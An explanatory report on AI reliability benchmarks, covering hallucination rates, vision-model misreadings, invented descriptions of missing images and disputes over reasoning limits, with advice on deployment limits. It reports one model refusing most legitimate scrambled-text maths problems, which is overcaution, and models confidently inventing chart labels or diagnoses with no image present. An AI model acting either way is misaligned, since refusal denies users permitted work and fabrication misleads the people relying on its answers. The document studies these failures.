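The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests whether models recognise gaps in their knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Models have no access to search, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, which publishes a "hallucination rate" for each:

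wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't get fully right.

When GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort failed to give a fully right answer, it gave a wrong one 92% of the time, compared with 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If each model had failed to give a fully right answer to 400 of 1,000 questions, Sol would have answered about 368 of those wrongly and Astra about 204. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, so its improvement didn't come from declining questions it could have answered. Still, Astra gave a wrong answer about half the time that it lacked the right one, despite explicit instructions to hold back.

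The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't get right, not the share of its answers that are wrong. In November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of the 61% it didn't get right), and Haiku about 22% (26% of 84%). Leaving aside partly right answers, 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it answered fewer questions, so its lower hallucination rate was no reason to trust its answers more than GPT-5's.

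The best recent models do much better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and under 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Excluding partial answers, about 7% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has a lower hallucination rate, 4%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Astra's 51%, because the new version of the test drops questions that had become too easy.

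This is good news for selective answering, and it reverses the 2024 pattern, when newer models had almost stopped declining to answer. However, the result covers only factual recall under instructions that encourage caution. A model may detect that it can't recall a date and still fail to detect that it has dropped a premise or misread the needle on a gauge.

The evidence on images is less encouraging, though also older. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) present SciFigBench, a test built on 250 charts from scientific papers. They blurred single labels that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart, then asked eight models about them. In one chart the hidden label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the figure. GPT-5.2 admitted uncertainty in 8% of such cases and made up an answer in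 96%, because a few responses did both. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71%, and no other model did so in more than 19%.

The two leading models described clear charts almost equally well, with GPT-5.2 scoring 91.6 and Gemini 90.2, so a company choosing between them on accuracy would have had no reason to expect such a difference. The form of the request also affected the results. GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable label 23% of the time when Oamen and colleagues asked for a general description of the chart, nearly three times as often as when they asked about the label directly.

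A system that always declined to read blurred labels would be too cautious, because the surroundings sometimes reveal the answer. If an axis runs 10, 20, blur, 40, the missing number is 30. Depending on the model, 14% to 66% of guesses were right when the hidden item could be inferred, compared with 5% to 14% when it couldn't.

They also asked about things that weren't in the chart, such as how some results compared with a nonexistent benchmark line. On a scale from 0 (accepting every false premise) to 1 (rejecting every one), Gemini scored 0.88 on these questions and GPT-5.2 scored 0.77. Both were better at refusing questions that the chart simply didn't have the information to answer. A user who misremembers a chart may therefore get a confident answer based on their mistake.

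Some errors may escape any confidence score. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to each next token with those of a stronger model. The share of the resulting error that was not reflected in the model's own uncertainty grew from 31% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% in one with 14 billion. After a model made something up, its uncertainty returned to normal within one token, but the raised risk of further errors lasted up to 23 times longer. This is a single preprint on fairly small models, and progress on AA-Omniscience suggests that larger models needn't get steadily worse at detecting gaps in their knowledge. Still, the paper offers a reason why the 30 errors left in the company's 800 answers could be the hardest to remove, since the model was confident in those answers.

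### Thresholds and reviewers need limits too

Advocates of written limits reply that a confidence threshold is itself a limit and needs the same testing as any other. In the example, 30 errors in 800 answers give a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 5.3% for the error rate, so a company that can tolerate 4% hasn't yet shown that it meets its target. It should also choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure the error rate on another, since the threshold that performs best on one set will perform slightly worse on others. After an update to the model, a confidence score of 80% may correspond to a different error rate than before.

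A model can also be confident when it shouldn't be. The SciFigBench results suggest that if a factory's camera slips out of focus, a model like GPT-5.2 may keep answering as though the image were clear. A conventional program can measure the sharpness of each photograph and reject the blurry ones before they reach the model. This fixed rule would prevent errors that selective answering misses.

The withheld answers usually go to a person, and people are unreliable checkers. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' outputs and asked them to judge each one correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which participants accepted wrong answers as correct rarely enough to be safe. They could tell that hard questions were hard, but they still accepted many wrong answers to them.

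According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert, one of the study's researchers, concluded that user supervision is not the solution because people rely too much on the models. The study proposes models that can decline to answer, or separate AI systems that supervise them. It therefore supports selective answering more than asking a person to read everything.

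Most participants weren't experts, and a technician would probably do better with gauges. The anagrams also suggest that review can work when answers are easy to check. Finding the word may be hard, but anyone can check that a proposed word uses the right letters. A reviewer can check a gauge reading at a glance, but checking a conclusion drawn from 30 refund rules means going through all 30 again, and a busy reviewer may just agree. If the company's reviewers see the assistant's withheld answers and wrongly accept 20 of the 70 errors, customers end up with 50 wrong answers in 1,000, or 5%. Having reviewers work out the answer before they see the assistant's would take longer but remove the temptation to agree.

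Using a second model as the checker is cheaper, but it works only if the two models make different mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring. Errors were also concentrated in questions that require updating a probability in light of new evidence and in topics where scientific knowledge is changing. A clinic's rules can reserve both kinds of question for a genetic counsellor, regardless of the model's confidence.

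## Whether visual errors follow identifiable patterns

A clinic can reserve certain questions for a counsellor only because it can specify them. Other written limits also depend on errors clustering under conditions somebody can describe. Advocates of checking doubt that visual errors cluster this way. Errors involving dials clearly do, but they could be an exception.

An early test called BlindTest suggested that visual errors do follow a pattern. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which asked models questions such as whether two circles overlapped or how many rows and columns a grid had. People hardly ever get such questions wrong, but the best model scored only 77.8%. The models became nearly perfect when there was more space between the shapes, a pattern that is easy to check because the gap can be measured in pixels.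 Probes also found the necessary information in the visual encoder's output, so the language model was apparently failing to use it. Those models are long out of date, and more recent tests are harder.

### Questions that people find easy

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 2,876 short questions about images. Each question had passed five checks: its wording was clear, it had one right answer, the image alone supplied that answer, the text alone didn't give it away, and three adults had each solved it separately within 60 seconds. Wrong answers are therefore unlikely to come from ambiguous questions or illegible pictures. However, a model could still have misinterpreted the required format, or the language model that graded the answers could have made a mistake.

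GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%, and the weakest model scored 24.0%. These scores count a question as solved if any one of three tries is right, so they can overstate accuracy on a single try, which is the figure that matters to someone who asks once and acts on the answer. Astra's single-try accuracy could be anywhere from about 22%, if it got each solved question right only once, to 65.6%, if it got them right every time.

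The benchmark also makes the models look worse because, after the five checks, Su and colleagues removed the questions that models already solved reliably. Suppose a model misreads 50 of 1,000 photographs of factory instruments, a failure rate of 5%. If someone removes 900 photographs that the model always reads correctly, its failure rate rises to 50% on the remaining 100, although the model hasn't changed. Su and colleagues don't report how many questions they removed or which models they used to choose them. Astra's 65.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how often it misreads images in general.

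The differences between kinds of question are more useful for finding patterns. The table shows results for some of the benchmark's 21 abilities.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% | 22.9% |
| Reading text content | 137 | 16.8% | 45.3% | 42.3% |
| Recognising characters | 484 | 19.6% | 53.9% | 66.9% |
| Recognising contours | 61 | 24.6% | 68.9% | 54.1% |
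| Tracing lines | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% | 84.2% |

All eight models did poorly at counting, and none scored above Astra's 27.5%. In an earlier round of tests, all eight failed every try on 61.8% of the counting questions, compared with 16.0% of questions across the whole benchmark. If the hardest questions had been spread evenly across abilities, the counting figure would also have been close to 16%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of pictures, since one has 106 matching rings, and counting those within a minute takes effort for people too.

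On line tracing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 25 questions and its successor, Astra, solved 21. That difference is too large to attribute to luck, even with so few questions. A company that had banned line tracing because of Sol's results would have had good reason to test again when Astra came out. Astra also more than doubled Sol's score on counting, but it still failed nearly three-quarters of the counting questions. The line-tracing result therefore supports the case for repair more strongly than the counting result does.

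Knowing that a model counts badly doesn't make its individual answers predictable. When asked how many rings matched the colour of a marked one, Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries, and three other models gave answers from 16 to 171. Some errors in reading text are more consistent. Four models read the word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito", the Spanish for "shout", on every try, replacing the printed word with a more likely one.

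That pattern is recognisable, but it is a poor basis for limiting deployment. Somebody would have to notice the misspelling before they could keep the picture away from the model, and by then they would have read the word themselves. Su and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't know how common they are.

### Counting, tracing and comparing

Models do far worse on tasks that take people more than one glance. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 such tasks with five images each. Depending on the task, the model has to find everything of one kind (such as all the closed loops in a tangle), follow a path, or compare details in different parts of the picture. A program drew each layout and recorded the answer, then the image generator GPT-image-2 made the drawing look like a photograph, for example by turning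 tangled loops into ropes on driftwood.

Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per image. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 items, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The human score also suggests that the image generator did not often add or drop a loop, because such errors would have made people disagree with the recorded answers too.

GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, but each task had only five images, too few to measure its success rate precisely. By the Wilson interval, a score of 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The overall score is more precise, with an interval of 6% to 19%. The benchmark therefore shows convincingly that these models were bad at this kind of visual task, but not which task they were worst at.

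The wrong answers themselves are more informative, because Zhang and colleagues could pool 18 runs of five models at different levels of reasoning effort. Models usually undercounted, and the share they missed grew with the true number. When they traced a path, most went wrong within the first step or two, and no model got a whole path right on the three tasks that asked for every step in order. Path length evidently wasn't the main difficulty, so a limit such as "paths of up to five steps" would have achieved little.

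On two tasks, the models had to say which parts of two pictures differed. They missed between 73% and 100% of the differences, depending on the run, and wrongly flagged at most 21% of the matching parts. GPT-5.5 missed every difference at its three highest levels of effort because it nearly always answered "none". With reasoning switched off, it found about a quarter of the differences but also raised more false alarms.

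This pattern suggests limiting which answers to accept, rather than which images to allow. Suppose a factory has a model compare photographs of 1,000 parts with older ones, and 100 of the parts have changed. At the rates from Claude Fable 5's most accurate run, the model would flag 23 of the changed parts and 54 of the unchanged ones. Of the 923 parts it called unchanged, 77 (8.3%) would actually have changed, only slightly below the 10% rate among all the parts. The factory should therefore give almost no weight to the answer "no difference", and it can apply that rule without knowing which photographs are difficult.

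Extra reasoning helped little. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, but also raised its cost per image nearly a hundredfold. Zhang and colleagues got better results from three coding agents, which could write and run their own image-processing programs. The agents solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the items, taking 12 to 15 minutes and costing $2.74 to $7.63 per image.

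The tools also changed how errors were distributed across tasks. The agents solved 43% to 66% of the comparison tasks, which a program can handle by cropping out a shape and measuring it. They solved 1, 3 and 10 of the 25 path tasks, and none solved any of the tangles of loops. In one maze, an agent's program treated a shadowed hedge as a path. The agent then looked at a picture of the resulting route and accepted it, even though it went through the hedge.

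Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a similarly uneven effect when they let o3, an older OpenAI model, crop and rotate images and run code. Its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 91.8% on puzzles about rotated real objects, but only from 35.5% to 46.8% on puzzles about finding the missing panel in a grid of abstract figures. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computing as well as the second look at the image. Whatever the cause, a model's failure modes depend on its tools, so a limit written for one set of tools may be wrong for another.

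### Where the errors come from

Researchers disagree about why models fail these tests. Zhang and colleagues blame perception. In Liu's tests with diagrams, however, 68% of the errors came after a model had copied the diagram perfectly.

Both findings can be true, because errors tend to occur in the step that takes the most work, and that step differs between the two sets of tasks. Liu's standard drawings are small and clean, and most of the work comes after reading them. Listing the lines in a small grid is easy, but counting its spanning trees takes a long calculation. The ActiveVision pictures are cluttered, and little work remains once a model has found what it needs. For example, after picking out every loop in a tangle, it only has to count them.

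For one kind of drawing, Liu also let the models write a program to do the calculation, and reading the drawing then became the weak point. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model, received an exact list of the lines in some large grids of 49 to 100 points, its programs answered 57 of 60 questions correctly. When it had to read the same grids from pictures and write the program in one go, it got 6 of 60 right.

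The model missed horizontal lines more often than vertical ones. On a new set of 96 large grids, it missed 2.8% of horizontal lines and 0.8% of vertical ones. When Liu rotated the picture by 90 degrees in other tests, the errors moved to the lines that were now horizontal. In drawings made to look like circuit boards, floor plans and transit maps, the model missed horizontal lines 4.7 times as often as vertical ones. At a 2.8% error rate, it would miss about two lines in a drawing with 75 horizontal lines, which is enough to make the answer wrong.

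In Liu's test, having the model read an image twice helped much less when both readings made the same mistakes. The model read each of the 96 grids twice, and Liu used a close-up to settle any disagreement. The final result was exactly right for 57 grids when both readings used the same upright picture, and for 86 when the second reading used a rotated copy. The two upright readings mostly missed the same lines, so those errors produced no disagreement to settle. Turning the picture upside down worked as well as a quarter turn, although it leaves horizontal lines horizontal.

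Agreement between repeated answers is therefore a poor reason for confidence when the answers come from the same view. Liu's main results come from Google's models, so another company's models may have a different blind spot or none.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, propose a third explanation, which is that a model can see the objects but lose track of which one it is referring to. In one example, GPT-5.4 mini identifies the ellipses in a picture by vague locations such as "on the left side" and counts one of them twice. When every shape has a number printed on it, the model lists the ellipses by number and counts them correctly.

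Researchers made pairs of pictures with the same shapes, question and answer, and added marks to only one picture in each pair. Printed numbers raised five models' accuracy at counting shapes by 6 to 17.5 percentage points. The numbers helped less when a model already had its own system for counting. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which numbered the shapes itself in about half of its answers, gained only 6 points.

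Other marks did little to improve counting. Shading the shapes raised accuracy by 1.7 points on average, and grid lines lowered it by 4.1, so the gain from numbers didn't come merely from adding marks. The problem also persisted in larger models. Chen and colleagues ran the counting test on six Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, and numbers raised accuracy for all six, by 9 to 23.5 points.

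Numbering the shapes may help in more than one way, though. The highest number in the picture gives the total number of shapes, which could stop the model from skipping any. Adding numerals to clock faces raised accuracy by up to 25 points when models had to put several clocks in order. When Claude Opus 4.7 stated a time, it was within five minutes for 28.6% of clocks with numerals, compared with 10.6% without them. People also find clocks easier to read with numerals, but their difficulty without them doesn't come from losing track of the clock.

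Restricting the use of an AI system for counting doesn't require knowing which explanation of its errors is right, and fixing the errors may not either. A factory could print numbers on the slots of a tray without waiting for a new model, and test whether the counts improve.

### Answers about images that aren't there

Looking for patterns in visual errors only makes sense if the answers depend on the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote visual questions in 20 subject areas and sent them to models without any images. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding the kind of instructions commonly used in benchmarks raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

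Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages. Some included details as specific as a car's number plate. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from five kinds of medical image that did not exist, such as chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and repeated each request 200 times. The model often answered "normal", but it diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis that was not based on any image.

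Of all these errors, a confident answer given without a usable image has the simplest condition to check for. Before passing the question to the model, an ordinary program can check that an image has arrived and reject a file that won't open or a picture that is entirely black. It is much harder to protect against images that are only partly unreadable, such as the chart with blurred labels that GPT-5.2 filled in with invented text.

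Asadi and colleagues define a model's mirage score on a benchmark as its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 60% of the questions right with the images and 45% without them has a mirage score of 75%, and the images have added only 15 percentage points. Across four leading models and six widely used benchmarks, the average was 70% to 80%. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones towards the top.

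Some of this is luck. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average, so the mirage score overstates how much the text reveals about the answers. But luck can't explain their most striking result. They took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, because it had learned patterns in how people and programs wrote the questions.

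A benchmark with guessable questions can misidentify where a model's errors cluster. Suppose a model scores 90% on questions about X-rays and 60% on questions about microscope slides. A hospital might allow the first use and forbid the second. But if the X-ray questions are merely easier to guess, the difference in scores doesn't show how well the model interprets either kind of image, and the hints in the test questions won't be there when it is used on real patients.

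To find questions that a model can answer without the image, testers often tell it that there is no image and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that models do markedly worse under this instruction than when they behave as though they had the image, so this screening will miss some guessable questions. Testers would do better to leave out the image without telling the model.

The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may report missing images more often. Guessing also doesn't work on every benchmark. GPT-5.5 solved only 2 of the 85 ActiveVision items without the images. A high score may mean very little if a model can guess the answers, but a low score on a benchmark like ActiveVision is hard to dismiss.

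### Errors in images that models draw

Image generators make mistakes that look related. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) had each student on an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, propose five tasks in October 2025 that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. After cleaning, 235 tasks remained, and a little over a third of them require a picture as the answer. Image generators have trouble with subjects such as a dog with five legs.

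Gemini 3 Pro Image, the best of six image generators, got 54.8% of the pictures right. GPT-Image-2 got 51.2%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 22.6%. Models that read images had trouble with some of the same things. The best score on counting objects in a picture was 57.1%, on 21 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% on all questions with images and 83.3% on text-only questions.

The students picked tasks that a chatbot had failed, so these percentages, like HumanSightBench's, are not general failure rates. The method also favors later models. A chatbot that fails a task once may pass it on the next attempt, so scores would rise a little even if nothing had improved. Santelmo and colleagues didn't test people on the tasks, and their grader was a model, which agreed with human judgment on 90.9% of the pictures in a sample. Still, the rise from 22.6% to 54.8% is probably too large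 for these effects to explain fully.

Models seem to favor the familiar both when they read images and when they draw them. With clocks, for example, the time 10:10 turns up in both tasks. The models that turned "cirto" into "grito" did something similar with a word. This doesn't prove a common cause, because different systems usually do the reading and the drawing, and the students' reading and drawing tasks weren't matched in pairs.

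The similarity has different consequences for deployment limits on image generation and image reading. An unusual request to a generator is easy to recognise before it starts, since anyone who asks for a five-legged dog knows that dogs have four legs, and the result can be checked by counting the legs. When a model reads an image, the unusual detail is hidden in the image, which a person may never look at.

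Errors may also depend on how the user makes the request. GPT-Image-2 failed about half of the students' tasks, most of which presumably described the picture in words. For ActiveVision, it worked from finished drawings and kept shapes and counts accurate enough that people recovered the recorded answer 96.1% of the time. A company that needs exactly twelve bolts in an illustration might do better to supply a rough sketch with twelve bolts than to ask for twelve in words.

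### Patterns that could go into a limit

Visual errors cluster by task, and counting is the best-supported case. Four separate groups found it to be a weak point, using different pictures and mostly different models. The conditions that lead to counting errors are partly measurable, since the models tested in ActiveVision missed a larger share as the number of objects grew. The benchmarks don't include a threshold above which counting becomes unsafe, so a company would have to find its own by testing with its own parts and photographs.

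Enforcing the limit would also require a rough estimate of how many objects there are before the model counts them. That is easy for a tray with ten slots but very hard for a heap of screws. Where no estimate is possible, the limit can instead forbid a whole task, such as counting loose parts. This is cruder but easier to enforce, like California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving.

A limit on using models to trace lines is reasonable for many models but may already be too strict for Astra. The ActiveVision results don't settle this, because ActiveVision tested older models on harder pictures than HumanSightBench did. Such a limit should expire when the model or its tools change. The same applies to a limit based on missed horizontal lines in large diagrams, where a second reading with the diagram rotated may work better than a ban.

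Some error patterns are specific to one model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.8% of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' puzzles about rotating abstract figures but only 35.1% of those about rotating real objects, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 55.1% of the abstract puzzles and 80.4% of the real-object ones. All three leading models did poorly on puzzles that involve abstract three-dimensional shapes, solving no more than 50%, compared with 85% for people.

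Within a task, the errors are much less orderly, and on this point the advocates of checking have the stronger argument. No ActiveVision item was solved by all six models in the main comparison, and the items one model solved overlapped little with those another solved. Astra's count of the rings also changed between attempts. A company that permits counting up to ten objects will still get some wrong totals, and it can't use these studies to predict which photographs will produce them.

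## Whether logical errors persist as models improve

Suppose a company limits the length of its refund policy because its AI assistant overlooks rules in longer ones. How soon the company should test again depends on why the assistant overlooks them. The error may be a weakness of current models that more training will remove, or it may result from how all language models work, in which case the next model will probably make it too.

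### What makes a failure "fundamental"

Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures into three types. Fundamental failures usually come from a model's architecture and affect many kinds of task. Application-specific limitations affect one field, such as moral judgment or mathematical word problems. Robustness failures occur when a model can solve a problem but fails after a slight change to it. These types overlap. For example, a model that gives too much weight to whatever it reads first has a fundamental failure, but a tester may notice it only as a robustness failure, when reordering the text changes the answer.

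The fundamental failures include miscounting, getting long multiplications wrong, and failing to combine two facts that the model handles well separately. Another is letting old information interfere with new. If a customer corrects an order number halfway through a conversation, the model may go back to the first one. The survey reports two main explanations for this interference. One is that models learn by predicting the next token, which rewards a plausible continuation more than careful reasoning. The other is that attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next, may spread too thinly when a task is complicated.

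The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, takes the survey as confirmation of something he has argued since 2012, that deep learning has no obvious way to perform logical inference. He points out that even systems sold as reasoning models still have major problems with reasoning, after close to a trillion dollars of spending. He wants companies to start looking for alternatives to language models. (He also discloses that Goodman, one of the survey's authors, once worked with him at a start-up.)

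The survey gives much stronger evidence that these problems exist than that they will last. Song and colleagues collected reports of failures, so their work can't show how common each one is or whether it is becoming rarer. Much of the research they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, and they report some progress. GPT-3 mostly failed standard tests of whether a model can work out what another person believes. The later o1-mini solves many of them, although small changes to the story can still cause it to fail.

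Calling a failure "fundamental" is a claim about where it comes from and doesn't predict how long it will last. The survey lists remedies for most of its fundamental failures, and some of them don't require changing the architecture. In arithmetic, Song and colleagues note that researchers are shifting from improving models' own abilities to using external tools. A model that can't reliably multiply two 12-digit numbers can pass them to a calculator, so a customer may never encounter the weakness even though it remains in the model.

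### Two early warnings

The best-known fundamental failure is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues first reported in 2023. A model whose training text includes the sentence "The head of maintenance at Plant 7 is Maria Keller" can answer the question of who runs maintenance at Plant 7, but may be unable to answer who Maria Keller is.

The likely cause is that models are trained to predict text in one direction. Learning to predict the next token in this sentence teaches a model to produce the name after the job title, but not the reverse. According to the survey, the problem doesn't affect BERT, an older model that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Some researchers argue that scale alone won't solve the problem. Most facts appear rarely in text, so even a huge collection will contain many of them in only one direction.

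Yet developers can reduce the problem by adding reversed versions of sentences to the training data. They have to choose the sentences carefully, because "every dial is a gauge" doesn't mean that every gauge is a dial. So the failure is rooted in how models learn, as Marcus would expect, but repairing it doesn't require abandoning language models. It is unclear how often current models still make the mistake. The mistake concerns facts that a model learned in training, so it should matter less to a company that puts its refund rules in the prompt.

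A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *GSM-Symbolic*, which raised doubts about models' scores on school mathematics. They turned word problems into templates and produced new versions by changing details such as names and numbers. A pupil who can work out the cost of three pumps for Anna can also work out the cost of seven for Omar, but models were less reliable. Adding irrelevant information could also cause them to make mistakes.

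Song and colleagues give two possible reasons for drops like these. A model may lack robustness, or it may be fitted too closely to public test questions. In the second case, the original score was too high, and the score on the new versions is a better estimate of what the model can do.

This failure seems to have lessened. In Golsefid's tests, the reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled both rewording and irrelevant sentences, which supports the case for fixing such errors.

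### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The argument about built-in limits intensified sharply in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

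Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart. The non-reasoning versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also started to write less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Supplying the solution method in the prompt barely helped in the two puzzles where they tried it.

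Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the tests were at fault. (Claude Opus, an AI model, wrote most of the paper, and Lawsen later corrected errors in the first version.) One objection, about the River Crossing puzzle, was plainly right. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the test counted every answer as a failure.

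*The Illusion of Thinking* now limits its river-crossing puzzles to fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say this changes little, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat for *k* people, where *k* is at most 3, can manage up to 2*k* − 1 pairs. The three-pair puzzle had a boat for two, which can manage up to three pairs, so the puzzle was solvable and the failures were genuine.

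Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of space. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks would take roughly 330,000 tokens, while the limit was 64,000. But 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and the models started to fail at 7 or 8. Lawsen accepts that these failures came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that was saving space would have cut its list of moves short instead of making a wrong move.

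Random slips could be another explanation, since even a small chance of error adds up over a long answer. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right would write 10,000 tokens without a mistake less than 37% of the time. But a first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move, and at that rate a model would finish the 31 moves for 5 disks only 46% of the time (0.975³¹). Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so the chance of a slip on each move must have been higher with more disks.

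The failures were also somewhat erratic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but make a mistake before move 50 with 12 disks. A company could still limit the number of disks, but it couldn't predict where in a long answer the first mistake would be.

Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues consider this result irrelevant. They argue that a model may have memorised the program because the puzzle is famous, and that a teacher who sets an exam on integration by hand doesn't learn whether a student can do it if the student uses software.

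That is a fair reply if the aim is to find out whether a model reasons. A factory that needs 255 correct steps should ask for the program and run it. In the Tower of Hanoi, at least, the models seem to have known how to solve the puzzle but been unable to carry out a long procedure without running code, which is a narrower failure than the paper's title suggests. This would also explain why giving them the method didn't help. River Crossing is better evidence of weak planning, because 11 crossings are too few for the length of the answer to matter. All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed are probably out of date.

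### Competition problems in disguise

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested newer models on disguised problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils. They altered the text in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged and that a program could reverse exactly. The prompt explained how to decode the text when necessary. Some alterations were mild, such as inserting "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Others mixed two problems line by line or letter by letter, reversed the order of the words, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid.

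GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by an average of 47% and Nemotron-7B's by 53%, though the paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 54%. On some alterations, such as mixing two problems letter by letter, Qwen3-30B got nothing right.

Most of these errors have little to do with logic. All the models did fairly well on "not not" and the other changes of wording, which are the closest to a test of logic. The open-weight models failed mainly when the alteration broke words into separate letters. Scrambled letters reach a model as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. Even Gemini's score on one set of problems fell from 99% when the text ran in horizontal rows of alternating direction to 65% when it ran up and down in columns. Golikov and colleagues also counted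 an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, and decoding the text uses some of those tokens.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost the same as Nemotron-7B, but for a different reason. It refused most of the problems with rearranged letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to disguise a forbidden request. Refusals are easier to deal with than wrong answers, and comparing only the two averages would hide this difference.

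Customers rarely write in zigzags, but a milder version of the problem could arise, for instance when software extracts text from a two-column page and mixes up the lines. A company that runs an open-weight model on such documents should check the extracted text first.

In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated, undisguised problems in a row and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. The closed models lost less accuracy. The researchers measured attention in some of the open-weight models and found that 10% to 16.5% of attention in the middle and later layers still went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one.

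Golikov and colleagues conclude that standard attention has a structural weakness and that future models should be able to clear away finished work. But attention to earlier problems may not be what causes the errors. The closed models did better, but their designs aren't public, so the reason could be a different architecture or just better training. In the meantime, a company can start a new conversation for each customer's question, which clears away the earlier work without a new model.

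### Long chains and contradictory rules

The refund assistant's supposed weakness is losing track of one rule among many. The closest test of this is in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, where Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models chains of up to 128 links, built from rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C". They told the models that the first item was true and asked whether the last one was, allowing the answers "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". A second set of tests hid a four-link chain among up to 128 irrelevant rules, and a third added a premise that contradicted the chain.

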